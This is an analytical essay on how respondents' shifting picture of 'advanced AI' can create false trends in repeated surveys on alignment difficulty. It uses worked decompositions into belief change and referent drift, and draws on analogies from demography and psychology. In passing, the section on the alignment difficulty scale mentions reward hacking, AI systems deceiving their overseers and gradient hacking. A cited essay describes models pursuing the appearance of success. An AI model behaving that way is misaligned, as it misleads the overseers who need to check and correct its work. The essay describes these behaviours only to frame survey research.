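# How shifting meanings of "advanced AI" create false trends in repeated surveys on AI alignment

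## What repeated surveys ask, and what "advanced AI" stands for in them

Several groups regularly survey researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) about how hard it will be to keep AI systems under control, and how badly things might go if control fails. The research project AI Impacts has run one of these survey series since 2016. Part of its questionnaire summarises the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Respondents then rate how hard this problem is compared with other problems in AI.

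A researcher who answered that question in 2016 might picture a different system if she were asked it again, word for word, at the end of 2026. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, but it could play only Go. If she imagined something a bit better than the best system she knew of, "highly advanced AI" might have meant a program with superhuman skill in a few narrow fields. In 2026, she would start from more capable systems. Leading models now outscore PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In November, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Mowshowitz is a commentator,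 and mathematicians would have to judge the proof, but news like this shapes what people picture whether or not it holds up.

If she now rates the problem as harder, we can't tell from her answer alone whether she has learned something discouraging about it or thinks the same as she did in 2016 but is answering about a more powerful machine.

The referent of a question is the system, or range of systems, that a respondent has in mind when answering. The referent of "advanced AI" is implicit because the respondent has to supply it. In this example, the 2026 answer and the researcher's reasoning are imaginary (the latest published AI Impacts data come from December 2024). She might have had the same hypothetical superintelligence in mind both times, in which case her referent would not have changed despite a decade of progress. Nobody appears to have directly measured how much the referent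 changes in questions about alignment, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Some evidence suggests that researchers disagree even about what exists today. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an online poll of 103 researchers by the technology outlet Cybernews in the first days of October 2026. In it, 22.3% said that artificial general intelligence already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. They disagreed even though the poll defined the term, roughly as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. The poll is too small for the percentages to be reliable. Still, if anything like a fifth of researchers think that human-level AI already exists, they would answer a question about "human-level AI" with current products in mind, while their colleagues would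 be answering about something years away.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, and alignment difficulty is how hard that is. People follow survey answers about it because there is no more direct measure. Papers and techniques accumulate, but whether they amount to progress on systems that nobody has built yet is a matter of judgement, and AI researchers are closer to the work than most people. A fall in expected difficulty therefore looks like a sign that alignment research is making progress, and a rise looks like a sign that it is losing ground. The people who run the surveys also report such trends. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that respondents have come to rate Russell's problem as more important, more urgent and harder than respondents did in 2016. They also warn that their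 respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

Each round of a repeated survey is called a wave. A repeated cross-section, such as the AI Impacts series, puts the same questions to a new sample in every wave. A panel returns to the same people, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does with scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers that panel's eighth wave, from April and May 2026.

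### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run four waves of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 participants in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The second wave came six years after the first, and the next two followed at fourteen-month intervals. ChatGPT came out between the second and third waves.

The organisers define an expert by publication record. In 2022 they invited researchers who had published in the previous year at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences, and in 2023 they added four more venues. They write to every author whose address they can find, pay people to take part and send many reminders. The invitation describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that worried or scornful researchers have little reason to select themselves in or out. AI Impacts' *FAQ*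 puts the response rate for 2023 at 15%. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the organisers sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 wave and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. The 1,580 are those who remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. The results came out in September 2026, about 21 months after the fieldwork.

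No respondent answers the whole questionnaire, because most questions go to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. On several topics, random subgroups get different wordings, which lets the organisers see how much the wording affects answers. As a result, the sample for any one question can be far smaller than the total number of respondents. Only 149 people answered the general question about the risk of human extinction in 2022, compared with 1,321 in 2023, so the small 2022 sample limits how reliably the two waves can be compared.

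Nearly all the questions stay the same from wave to wave. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes that wave as a rerun of its predecessors, and the FAQ lists consistency among the survey's strengths because it means the organisers "can accurately report changes over time". Repeating a question verbatim removes the error that comes from differences in wording. But where a question doesn't specify which system it refers to, the same words can come to stand for a different system, and nothing in the questionnaire will show it. Before launch, the organisers have test respondents take the survey while talking aloud about what they think the questions mean. Repeating that exercise in every wave, and asking each time which system people have in mind, would be a simple way to start tracking such changes.

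Some questions define the capability explicitly. The best-known example is high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, which the questionnaire defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt. Because "every task" doesn't change meaning as products improve, respondents in 2016 and 2024 were given the same standard, regardless of how far existing systems fell short of it.

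However, the HLMI definition only sets a minimum, so a question about HLMI's long-run impact leaves respondents to decide whether to imagine machines that barely meet it or machines that far exceed it. Respondents also seem to read even explicit definitions loosely. When the survey asks about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the forecast date is decades later, although the two events sound nearly identical. Grace and colleagues report a gap of more than sixty years in each of the first three waves and say they don't know why; in the 2024 wave it was 56 years, according to Portfolio. Even so, HLMI is much more clearly defined than "advanced AI".

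### How the questions express difficulty

Surveys rarely ask directly how hard alignment is. Their most quoted answers are probabilities of a bad outcome. AI Impacts asks some respondents how likely it is that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. It asks others a broader question about "future AI advances", and since 2023 it has asked a third group that broader question with a limit of a hundred years. The question about control is the closest to alignment, but it still measures difficulty only indirectly. Someone who thinks alignment is close to hopeless, but expects governments to stop anyone from building the dangerous systems, will give a low probability.

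The question built on Russell's argument asks respondents to rate the difficulty of alignment against other problems in AI, on a five-point scale from "much easier" to "much harder." Respondents' understanding of both alignment and the other problems can change between surveys, and the two changes may well push answers in opposite directions. Many of the problems in AI in 2016 have since become routine, so a researcher who compares alignment with whatever is still unsolved in 2026 is using a different list. If the remaining problems are harder than those on the old list, alignment could rank lower in difficulty without becoming any easier.

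The AI alignment difficulty scale, a framework that circulates on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, instead ranks scenarios by how demanding a technique alignment would require. Near the bottom, the main problem is reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing the task, and fairly simple methods can deal with it. Higher up, systems deceive their overseers. Towards the top, the problems include gradient hacking, where a model acts during training so as to influence how the training changes it. Checking whether alignment has worked also gets harder at higher levels, which is part of why those scenarios are bad.

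A level on this scale is more specific than "harder" because it commits the respondent to a claim about which methods will and won't work. But the question still has to specify which system those methods are for. Training on human ratings may be enough for a customer-service chatbot but fail for a system whose work the raters can't follow. A respondent can consistently hold both views, and will pick a low or high level depending on which system comes to mind.

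### Why an average can move

If the average answer to one of these questions rises between two waves, the natural reading is belief change, meaning that respondents now think differently about a system of the same fixed capability. For example, they may have seen an oversight method fail on the kind of model they already had in mind and revised their estimate for that kind of model. People hope to learn about belief change from the trend because it bears on whether the research is working.

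The average can also rise through referent drift, in which the wording stays the same but respondents picture a different system from one wave to the next. If people think more capable systems are harder to align, and they picture more capable systems in later waves, the average rises even though nobody has changed their mind about any given system. Drift can also hide a change in opinion. Researchers might grow more optimistic about systems at every level of capability, but the average could stay flat because they now picture more capable ones.

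Readers can miss even an openly changed definition, as the label HLMI shows. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the AI Impacts results but explains HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition comes from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. It sets a much lower bar than the AI Impacts definition, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Anyone who joined the two surveys into a single HLMI series would see a jump caused by the change in definition.

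Changes in the sample can also create false trends. The AI Impacts survey expanded from two venues to six in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among respondents from the new and old venues, so the expansion probably explains little. Portfolio reports that the organisers of the 2024 wave think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. The same invitation rule can therefore reach a different population from one wave to the next. Response rates also differ between groups. In 2023, women took part at about two thirds of the base rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes. People with an undergraduate degree from Asia were also less likely to reply, and they gave higher median estimates of extinction risk. If either group's share of respondents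 changes between waves, the average changes too.

In practice, these causes occur together. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, with a question adapted from the 2023 AI Impacts wave. Before the event, the median answer on extinction or severe disempowerment fell in the 40–60% band, while the AI researchers' median had been 5%. The paper lists sensible explanations for the difference: a self-selected audience, a different population, an added parenthesis with the word "unimpeded", answer bands instead of a typed number, and more than two years of considerable progress in AI. Most of these are changes of sample or wording, but progress in AI affects the answers only through its effect on respondents. They may come to think that a given kind of system is more dangerous, which is belief change, or they may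 simply picture a more powerful system, which is referent drift. We can't distinguish the two from the survey numbers.

Attributing a trend to referent drift requires first ruling out the other explanations. Old questionnaires show whether a definition changed. Reweighting can correct for shifts in the sample if the organisers recorded the relevant traits, and a panel mostly avoids the problem by surveying the same people again. Belief change is much harder to exclude. Like referent drift, it can happen within the same person while the wording stays constant, so asking a panel the same vague question every year separates the two no better than asking a fresh sample. Separating them requires a question that specifies the same system each time.

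## How a shift in the imagined system moves the average answer

Someone who has thought about alignment for a while usually has several estimates of its difficulty, one for each kind of system. For example, *Alignment is not solved*, an essay by a researcher at Anthropic, reports that fairly simple changes to training have made Anthropic's recent models behave much better. The writer thinks that a system as good as humans at alignment research is within reach, but that aligning superintelligence "might end up being extremely difficult", because many of today's methods rely on people being able to read and understand what a model does.

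### Two waves, two systems

A respondent's difficulty curve collects such estimates in one function. Write c for how capable a system is, and p(c) for the respondent's estimate of the chance that alignment fails at that level of capability. Write w(c) for the share of respondents who picture a system of capability c when they read the question. If, to keep things simple, all respondents have the same curve, the average answer in a wave is

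average = Σ w(c) × p(c)

where Σ means adding up over every level that anybody pictures. The organisers see the average. They don't see w(c) or p(c).

Suppose some respondents picture a system that can do tasks that take a skilled person a day, and others picture one that can do tasks that take a month. They put the risk of alignment failure at 20% for the first system and 35% for the second. In wave 1, 30% of respondents picture the first system and 70% the second, so the average answer is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 35 = 30.5%. In wave 2, 70% picture the first and 30% the second, so the same estimates give an average of 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 35 = 24.5%.

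The average fell six points even though no respondent in the example became more optimistic. Every respondent would still answer 20% to a question about the day-long system and 35% to a question about the month-long one. A journalist writing a headline about the fall would probably report that researchers had become more optimistic.

If bad news between the waves leads everyone to raise both estimates by six points, to 26% and 41%, the average with the wave 2 shares is 0.3 × 41 + 0.7 × 26 = 30.5%, the same as in wave 1. The series is flat even though every respondent thinks the problem has got worse. This may be the more harmful case for a reader who wants to know whether alignment research is keeping up, because a flat line gives nobody a reason to look for an explanation.

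Demographers have long dealt with the same problem. A country's crude death rate, the number of deaths per thousand people, is an average of the death rates at each age, weighted by the number of people of that age. Vaupel and Canudas Romo (2002), in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, separated the effects of changes in death rates at given ages from those of changes in age structure for several countries. In the Netherlands, the crude rate rose from 8.63 to 8.70 between 1991 and 1997. Changes in the death rates at given ages lowered it by about 0.075 a year, but the changing age structure raised it by about 0.087. The overall rate therefore rose even though people of a given age had, on average, become less likely to die. Age corresponds to the capability of the imagined system in AI surveys, with the important difference that statistics offices have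 data on people's ages.

### Splitting a change into belief and drift

Using subscripts for the two waves, the change in the average is the sum of three terms:

- belief term: Σ w₁(c) × [p₂(c) − p₁(c)]
- drift term: Σ [w₂(c) − w₁(c)] × p₁(c)
- interaction: Σ [w₂(c) − w₁(c)] × [p₂(c) − p₁(c)]

The belief term is how much the average answer would have changed if everyone had kept picturing the same system as in wave 1. The drift term is how much it would have changed if the imagined systems had shifted but the estimates for each system had stayed the same. In the example where nobody changes their mind, the belief term is zero and the drift term is −0.4 × 35 + 0.4 × 20 = −6 points. In the example with bad news, a belief term of +6 cancels a drift term of −6.

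The interaction is zero in both examples, the second time because both estimates rose by the same amount. It won't usually be zero. Say the bad news concerns only the month-long system, and respondents raise that estimate from 35% to 45% while leaving the day-long one at 20%. The shares shift as before. The average then goes from 30.5% to 27.5%, a fall of three points, and there are several defensible ways of dividing it up:

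| How the change is split | Belief | Drift | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 as the base | +7 | −6 | −4 |
| Wave 2 as the base | +3 | −10 | +4 |
| Averages of the two waves | +5 | −8 | none |

*The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* (Jann 2008) gives the general formulas for the two versions with an interaction term. Economists mostly use them to study how much of the pay gap between men and women comes from differences in education and experience, and how much from different pay for the same education and experience. Changing the base group changes the size of the components and reverses the sign of the interaction.

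Some analysts fold the interaction into one of the other terms. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) points out that this amounts to assuming one factor changed before the other. It adds that the results can differ greatly when the interaction is large. If the respondents in the table changed their minds first and the system they pictured second, the split is +7 and −10. In the opposite order, it is +3 and −6. The Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* recommends a method with no interaction term, because purely additive effects are easier to interpret. With two factors, this method uses the averages of the two waves.

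Every split in this example shows that respondents became more pessimistic and that drift hid the change, but the size of the belief change ranges from three to seven points. It is seven points for the mix of systems that respondents had in mind in wave 1 and three points for the wave 2 mix. An organiser who knew the difficulty curve could avoid choosing between splits by publishing the estimate for each system separately.

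### What decides the direction

For a fixed curve, the drift term is positive when respondents consider the systems that gain share riskier than those that lose it. Vaupel and Canudas Romo write the general form as a covariance between the quantity being averaged and the growth of its weight. With only two systems, the term is the change in the share of people picturing the more capable system, multiplied by the gap between the two estimates, so it is zero if the estimates are equal. In the example, it is −0.4 × 15, or −6 points.

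The direction in which the average answer moves depends on whether respondents start imagining a more or less capable system, and on whether answers rise or fall with capability over that range.

If people keep picturing something a bit better than the best existing system, the system they imagine becomes more capable as AI improves, and this can happen even within a survey wave. The Forecasting Research Institute opened the eighth wave of its expert panel on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. The model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, which was already in the range that the median panelist had forecast for 2026. Panelists who answered in April may have had a different idea of the best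 available system from those who answered in mid-May.

The imagined system can also become less capable, if "advanced AI" once made people think of a hypothetical machine and now makes them think of a product on their phone. A little evidence exists on what Americans picture, but it concerns "AI" rather than "advanced AI". In *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults what technology first comes to mind. About three in ten named chatbots or a particular brand of chatbot, and 8% named robots or science fiction. In August 2023, the polling company YouGov gave people ten options, and 20% chose robotic automation systems, 13% text-generation tools and 10% customer support chatbots.

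Those two polls don't establish a shift from robots to chatbots, because Pew's respondents answered in their own words and YouGov's percentages come from people who chose from a list. When YouGov let people answer in their own words, chatbots were already among the most common replies, alongside robots and virtual assistants. In the same poll, people aged 45 and over were more likely to think of robotics, while younger adults were more likely to think of text generators. A change in the ages of a sample could therefore change how many respondents have each kind of system in mind, even if nobody's idea of AI changed.

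More specific labels may not help much. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports how soon Americans surveyed in 2023 expected various kinds of AI. Among those who didn't answer "never", the median was five years for human-level AI, five years for superintelligence and two years for artificial general intelligence. Respondents might give human-level AI and superintelligence the same date because they expect one to follow quickly from the other. It's harder to explain why the median for general intelligence was three years earlier than for human-level AI, since experts often use the two terms almost interchangeably. Members of the public probably attach looser meanings to these labels than researchers do, so the result is only a warning that a more specific label may not make respondents imagine the same system.

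How people picture AI may also affect their survey answers. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a US sample for metaphors for AI, collecting over 12,000 responses over twelve months, and found that the metaphors predict how much people trust it. However, distrust could instead lead people to choose unflattering metaphors. The finding also concerns trust in AI rather than estimates of how difficult alignment is.

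### A curve that doesn't always rise

The examples so far assume that people think more capable systems are harder to align. That seems plausible for the most capable systems, whose work becomes too difficult for their overseers to check. Among less capable systems, greater capability may make alignment easier, because a system that understands instructions better is less likely to misinterpret them and do something nobody wanted.

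*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models as becoming more aligned as they become more capable, across several measures, including how well they comply with the developer's written specification, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. How survey answers change with the capability of the imagined system therefore depends on what the question counts as failure. The same respondent could think that more capable systems are less likely to ignore an instruction but more likely to cause a catastrophe. If respondents with this view began to imagine a more capable system, their average estimate would fall on a question about the risk of ignored instructions and rise on a question about the risk of extinction.

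Comparisons between successive models are weak evidence about the slope, however. *Alignment is not solved* uses an automated audit as its main measure, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, did much better on this audit than Opus 4 had in May. Opus 4.5 was more capable, but Anthropic had also learned more about how to train it, whereas a difficulty curve compares systems of different capability given what is known at one date. A researcher who reads about Opus 4.5 might conclude that the curve slopes down or that the whole curve has dropped, but only the second conclusion is the kind of change in belief that a survey is meant to measure.

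If the curve falls and then rises, steady progress at the frontier can push the average down and then up. A respondent might put the risk at 30% for a system that can manage only a few minutes of work, 20% for the day-long system and 35% for the month-long one. As the system they picture improves, their answer drops by ten percentage points and then climbs by fifteen. A reader of that series would see optimism followed by alarm, even though the respondent's estimate for each system stayed the same.

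### Respondents who move the average most

Real respondents have different curves. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, also by someone at Anthropic, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but, as its title says, considers the overall problem hard and unsolved, which makes for a steep curve. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* takes the opposite view of current models. It describes them as pursuing the appearance of success at a task, and considers this a serious problem that would eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved it. Someone who holds that view may well have a flatter curve, because their estimate for current systems is already high.

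Each person's contribution to drift is the difference between two points on their own curve, divided by the number of respondents. People with flat curves add nothing, however much the system they imagine changes. Suppose that 90 of 100 respondents say 5% about any system, while the other ten say 10% about the day-long system and 80% about the month-long one. If those ten imagine the month-long system in wave 1 and the day-long one in wave 2, the average falls from 12.5% to 5.5%, even though nobody has changed their mind about either system.

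AI researchers' answers vary so widely that the average can shift if a small share of them imagine a different system. Answers to the 2023 AI Impacts question about extinction or severe disempowerment ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the mean as 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%, because a minority of high answers pulls the mean up. Nobody knows whether those respondents are more pessimistic than their colleagues about the same system or are picturing a more powerful one. If 66 of the 1,321 respondents (one in twenty) had pictured something more dangerous and given answers 60 percentage points higher, the mean would have risen by three points. In 2022, when only 149 people answered the question, one respondent answering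 90% instead of 5% would have raised the mean by more than half a point.

Reporting the median instead of the mean helps when a small group with unusual views changes what it pictures, but not when people in the middle of the distribution do. In the case of the 90 and the ten, the median stays at 5%. In the original example, 70% of respondents answer 35% in wave 1 and 70% answer 20% in wave 2, so the median shows a larger false drop than the mean, 15 points instead of six. The three-term split also doesn't apply to the median, because a median isn't a weighted sum.

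### Why the answers alone can't separate the two

Drift doesn't have to leave a recognisable mark in the data, even in a panel that tracks each person's answers. Suppose a panel has 100 members whose answers follow the pattern in the left-hand columns of this table. Two quite different histories fit that pattern.

| Members | Answers in waves 1 and 2 | History A: only the pictures change | History B: only the beliefs change |
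|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20%, then 20% | Picture the day-long system both times | Think the month-long system has a 20% risk both times |
| 30 | 35%, then 35% | Picture the month-long system both times | Think the month-long system has a 35% risk both times |
| 40 | 35%, then 20% | Picture the month-long system, then the day-long one | Lower their estimate for the month-long system from 35% to 20% |

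In history A, everyone keeps the curve from the original example. In history B, everyone pictures the month-long system in both waves, and 40 people become more optimistic about it. The average falls from 30.5% to 24.5% in both histories. The medians, the spread of answers and each person's sequence of answers are also the same in both.

Two histories fit any set of answers exactly, one with no drift in the imagined system and one with no change in belief. In the history with no drift, each respondent pictures one system throughout, and their estimate for it in each wave equals the answer they gave. In the history with no belief change, each respondent has a permanent curve that runs continuously from 0% for a harmless system to 100% for the most dangerous one imaginable. Every possible answer lies somewhere on that curve, and in each wave the respondent pictures the system at the point that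 matches their answer. Any number of mixtures of the two histories also fit exactly, so no statistic calculated from the answers can distinguish them.

An organiser could reasonably reject a few of these histories as far-fetched, but that requires an assumption from outside the data. Manski (1993), in *Adolescent Econometricians*, makes the same argument about research on schooling. Economists can see whether a young person enrols, and want to know how expected earnings lead to that choice. If they don't know what the young person expected, they can only infer a decision rule that holds if their assumption about those expectations is right. In an alignment survey, the system a respondent pictures corresponds to the expected earnings.

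A bigger sample doesn't help either. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (1992), Manski separates statistical problems, which are worst in small samples, from identification problems, which would remain even with a sample of unlimited size. Surveying every AI researcher both times would give the two averages exactly, but both histories would still fit them. Manski also stresses that identification can be partial, so an organiser who can defend a limit on how far the pictures moved may be able to put bounds on the change in belief.

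The shape of the distribution doesn't by itself show which system people pictured. If the answers form two humps, they may come from two groups of respondents, which would make the distribution what statisticians call a finite mixture. *Nonparametric Analysis of Finite Mixtures* (2018) shows that it's possible to recover the component groups under fairly weak assumptions. The method needs an additional observed variable that shifts the answers within each group in a restricted way. Even when it succeeds, it doesn't identify what distinguishes the groups. The people at 20% might be picturing a weak system, as in history A, or be optimists about a strong one, as in history B.

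The usual reading of a repeated survey therefore assumes that respondents picture the same system each time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists as a strength of surveys that asking similar questions at different times can capture how experts update after events such as the release of GPT-3. That is reasonable if the question specifies the system, but if it doesn't, a famous release might also change which system people picture.

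Asking respondents which system they had in mind would supply some of the missing information. The 2026 study *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* uses data on each job's occupation, industry and seniority to divide a change in average exposure to AI into a shift between kinds of job, changes within each kind, and an interaction between the two. Survey organisers could similarly sort answers by the system each respondent pictured.

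Comparing only respondents who report picturing the same system can still mislead the survey's organisers if the people who switch systems hold different views from those who don't. Suppose half the respondents are optimists who put the risk at 10% for the day-long system and 20% for the month-long one, and half are pessimists who say 30% and 50%. In wave 1 everyone pictures the month-long system, and the average is 35%. In wave 2 the pessimists picture the day-long system instead. Their departure lowers the average among people picturing the month-long system from 35% to 20%, which looks like a large change of belief. If the organisers had asked every respondent about the month-long system in both waves, the average would have been 35% each time.

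## Evidence that people's reference points move

Survey answers alone can't show whether respondents are thinking of a different system than before, so identifying referent drift requires other evidence. Researchers in management, medicine and psychology noticed long ago that people sometimes change their answers because a question has come to mean something different to them. AI surveys provide another kind of evidence, because their organisers have changed definitions and tested several wordings at once.

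### Three types of change in workplace surveys

In the 1970s, companies judged teamwork workshops by giving staff the same questionnaire before and after. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager argued in *Measuring Change and Persistence in Human Affairs* (1976) that a difference between the answers could reflect three kinds of change. Alpha change is a real change measured on a constant scale. In beta change, respondents recalibrate the scale, so the same number stands for a different amount. In gamma change, they redefine what they are rating.

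A manager might score the trust in her team at 4 out of 7 before a workshop. If her colleagues then come to trust each other more and she raises the score to 5, that is alpha change. If the workshop shows her how much trust a team can have, she might lower the score to 3 although nothing in her team has changed, which is beta change. If she used to take trust to mean that people kept their promises, and now takes it to mean that they tell each other bad news, her two scores measure different things. This is gamma change, which *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, by the management researchers Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, describes as the redefinition of a "referent variable".

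In an alignment survey, belief change is alpha change. Beta change occurs if, for example, a researcher now needs to see a bigger obstacle before she will tick "much harder". Referent drift is closest to gamma change, because "advanced AI" has come to mean something else. But gamma change can also affect the word "alignment". A researcher who once thought only of badly specified goals may now include systems that deceive their overseers. She may then rate the problem as harder for an equally capable system, so specifying the system in the question wouldn't prevent this change.

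The three types were controversial from the start. Lindell and Drexler attacked the argument in 1979. Golembiewski and Billingsley (1980), in *Measuring Change in OD Panel Designs*, replied that their tests on a panel from one workplace project had shown common definitions of change to be "seriously inadequate". Others looked for ways to tell the types apart. Terborg (1982), in *On the Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, compared two techniques that work on individual respondents and concluded that the one by Bedeian and his co-authors could cause serious problems of interpretation. Such techniques need answers from the same people before and after, so the AI Impacts organisers, who draw a new sample in every wave, couldn't apply them even if everyone agreed on which was best.

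### Patients who rate their own health

People with a serious illness sometimes rate their quality of life about as highly as healthy people do, and a patient whose condition has worsened may report no change. In *Integrating Response Shift into Health-Related Quality of Life Research*, Sprangers and Schwartz (1999) attributed such ratings to "response shift". When people's health changes, they may adopt new standards, change which parts of life matter most to them, or define quality of life differently. The paper presents a theoretical model, so it doesn't establish how large the effect is.

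When patients' standards change, they use the rating scale differently. After a month in hospital, a patient might give a day without pain 9 out of 10, when she would once have given it 6. A changed definition is closer to a change of referent. Before her illness, she may have based her rating on sport and work, and now she may base it on time with her family. But she is rating her own life both times, whereas an AI researcher can be rating a completely different machine the second time. The research on patients is therefore better evidence that people's standards change than that their referents do.

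A common way to measure response shift is to ask patients after treatment to rate their earlier state again. Suppose a patient rates her fatigue at 4 out of 10 before treatment and 6 afterwards, but then re-rates the earlier fatigue as 2 by her present standards. Her original ratings show a rise of two points, while the retrospective rating suggests a rise of four. The method relies on memory, and someone who is exhausted now might underestimate how tired she was before. Schwartz and colleagues pooled the available studies in 2006 and found generally small effects. The organiser of an AI panel could ask members to look back in the same way, but they would have to remember what "advanced AI" made them picture at the time of the earlier survey, before several product launches.

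### Categories that widen and shrink

David Levari and colleagues tested how people apply a category when its members become rarer (*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, *Science*, 2018). In one experiment, they showed participants 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, they gradually cut the share of blue dots from half to 6% for some participants. Those participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Participants for whom the share stayed the same didn't do this.

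The category "blue" also widened when the experimenters warned people in advance, and when they told people to be consistent and paid them for it. When blue dots became more common instead, the category shrank. The effect also appeared in more complicated judgements. As threatening faces became rare, participants began to see neutral faces as threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rare, they began to reject innocuous ones. In a 2022 paper, Levari argued that the effect can be explained by an older theory that people judge each item against the range of items they have recently seen and how often each kind came up.

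These experiments are strictly about the response scale. Participants could see the dot, so it was clear what the question referred to, and only the line between "blue" and "not blue" moved. But people draw the same kind of line when they decide which systems count as "advanced AI", and if that line moves, the term refers to different systems. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that researchers surveyed in 2016 didn't expect machines to write high-school essays until about 2026. Programs that do this are now widespread. If "advanced" narrows as "blue" did when blue dots became common, respondents will reserve it for more capable systems.

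The threshold for calling a model "misaligned" might instead fall. If models misbehave less often, researchers may begin to count minor lapses they would once have ignored, and so rate the problem as no easier than before. The system people picture and their standard for failure could therefore change at the same time.

Surveys of AI researchers are very different from experiments with coloured dots, however. Levari's participants made hundreds of quick judgements in one sitting, while AI researchers answer a few questions at intervals of a year or more and have time to think about their field in between. The experiments make it plausible that people can change a category without intending to, but they don't show how far the meaning of "advanced AI" has moved. The result on payment also suggests that just asking respondents to be consistent might not help much.

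### Why survey organisers gave up "human-level"

Organisers of AI surveys were already worried about what respondents pictured before the current series began. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report a survey they sent in 2012 and 2013 to 549 people in four groups, of whom 170 replied. They avoided "human-level intelligence" because they found the idea elusive and expected it to provoke resistance. They also avoided established terms such as "artificial general intelligence", which respondents would have associated with a particular camp. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and asked about a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical human.

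One expert replied that he couldn't say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought that they should have explained "most", which could refer to most professions or to the professions that most workers have. A few common occupations employ a great many people, so a machine could do most workers' jobs and still fail at most professions.

Müller and Bostrom's question about outcomes is more ambiguous. Respondents had to assume that HLMI exists and estimate its long-run impact on humanity, but they had just answered a question about machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. Müller and Bostrom also discuss the answers under the heading "The impact of superintelligence". Some respondents may have pictured a machine that matches a typical human, while others pictured the far more powerful one. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance to an extremely bad outcome,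 but the group averages ranged from 6% among members of a Greek AI association to 24% among people who had attended conferences on general AI. Nobody can tell how much of that difference comes from disagreement about the same machine and how much from picturing different ones.

AI Impacts started from this definition in 2016 but extended it from most professions to every task. Its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) explains that the organisers made the change partly because they feared people had read earlier definitions as "a relatively low level of performance". Respondents who take the stricter definition seriously should give later dates, and they did. The median date for an even chance was 2057, compared with 2035 to 2050 in earlier surveys, even though machine learning had advanced a great deal since then.

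It is hard to say how much of that delay comes from the definition, because the samples differed too. Müller and Bostrom's overall median was 2040, but the median for the most-cited AI authors in their survey, who were probably the closest match to AI Impacts' conference authors, was 2050. That was 37 years away in 2013, compared with the forecast of about 40 years from the 2016 respondents. On this comparison, the much stricter definition added only a few years, although just 29 of the most-cited authors replied and progress in AI may have shortened the later forecast. The organisers had reason to worry about how people had read the old definition, but nobody had asked the earlier respondents what they took it to mean.

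### "Every task" and "every occupation"

The clearest sign that wording matters is the gap between the AI Impacts forecasts for when machines could do every task and every occupation. In the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues reported a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks, 24 years away (1,714 respondents), and by 2116 for occupations, 93 years away (774 respondents).

In 2016, the organisers also asked about individual jobs. These are the medians from the version of the survey that asked respondents to name a number of years:

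| What machines would be able to do | Median years until an even chance, from 2016 |
|---|---|
| Truck driver's job | 10 |
| Surgeon's job | 30 |
| Every task (HLMI) | 40 |
| AI researcher's job | 50 |
| Every occupation | 90 |
| A job that the respondent expects to be among the last automated | 100 |

Respondents expected machines to be able to do every task ten years before they could do an AI researcher's job, which is impossible if "every task" includes AI research. People who read the HLMI definition may picture a very capable machine that falls well short of it. If so, even an explicit definition doesn't fix what respondents have in mind as firmly as intended.

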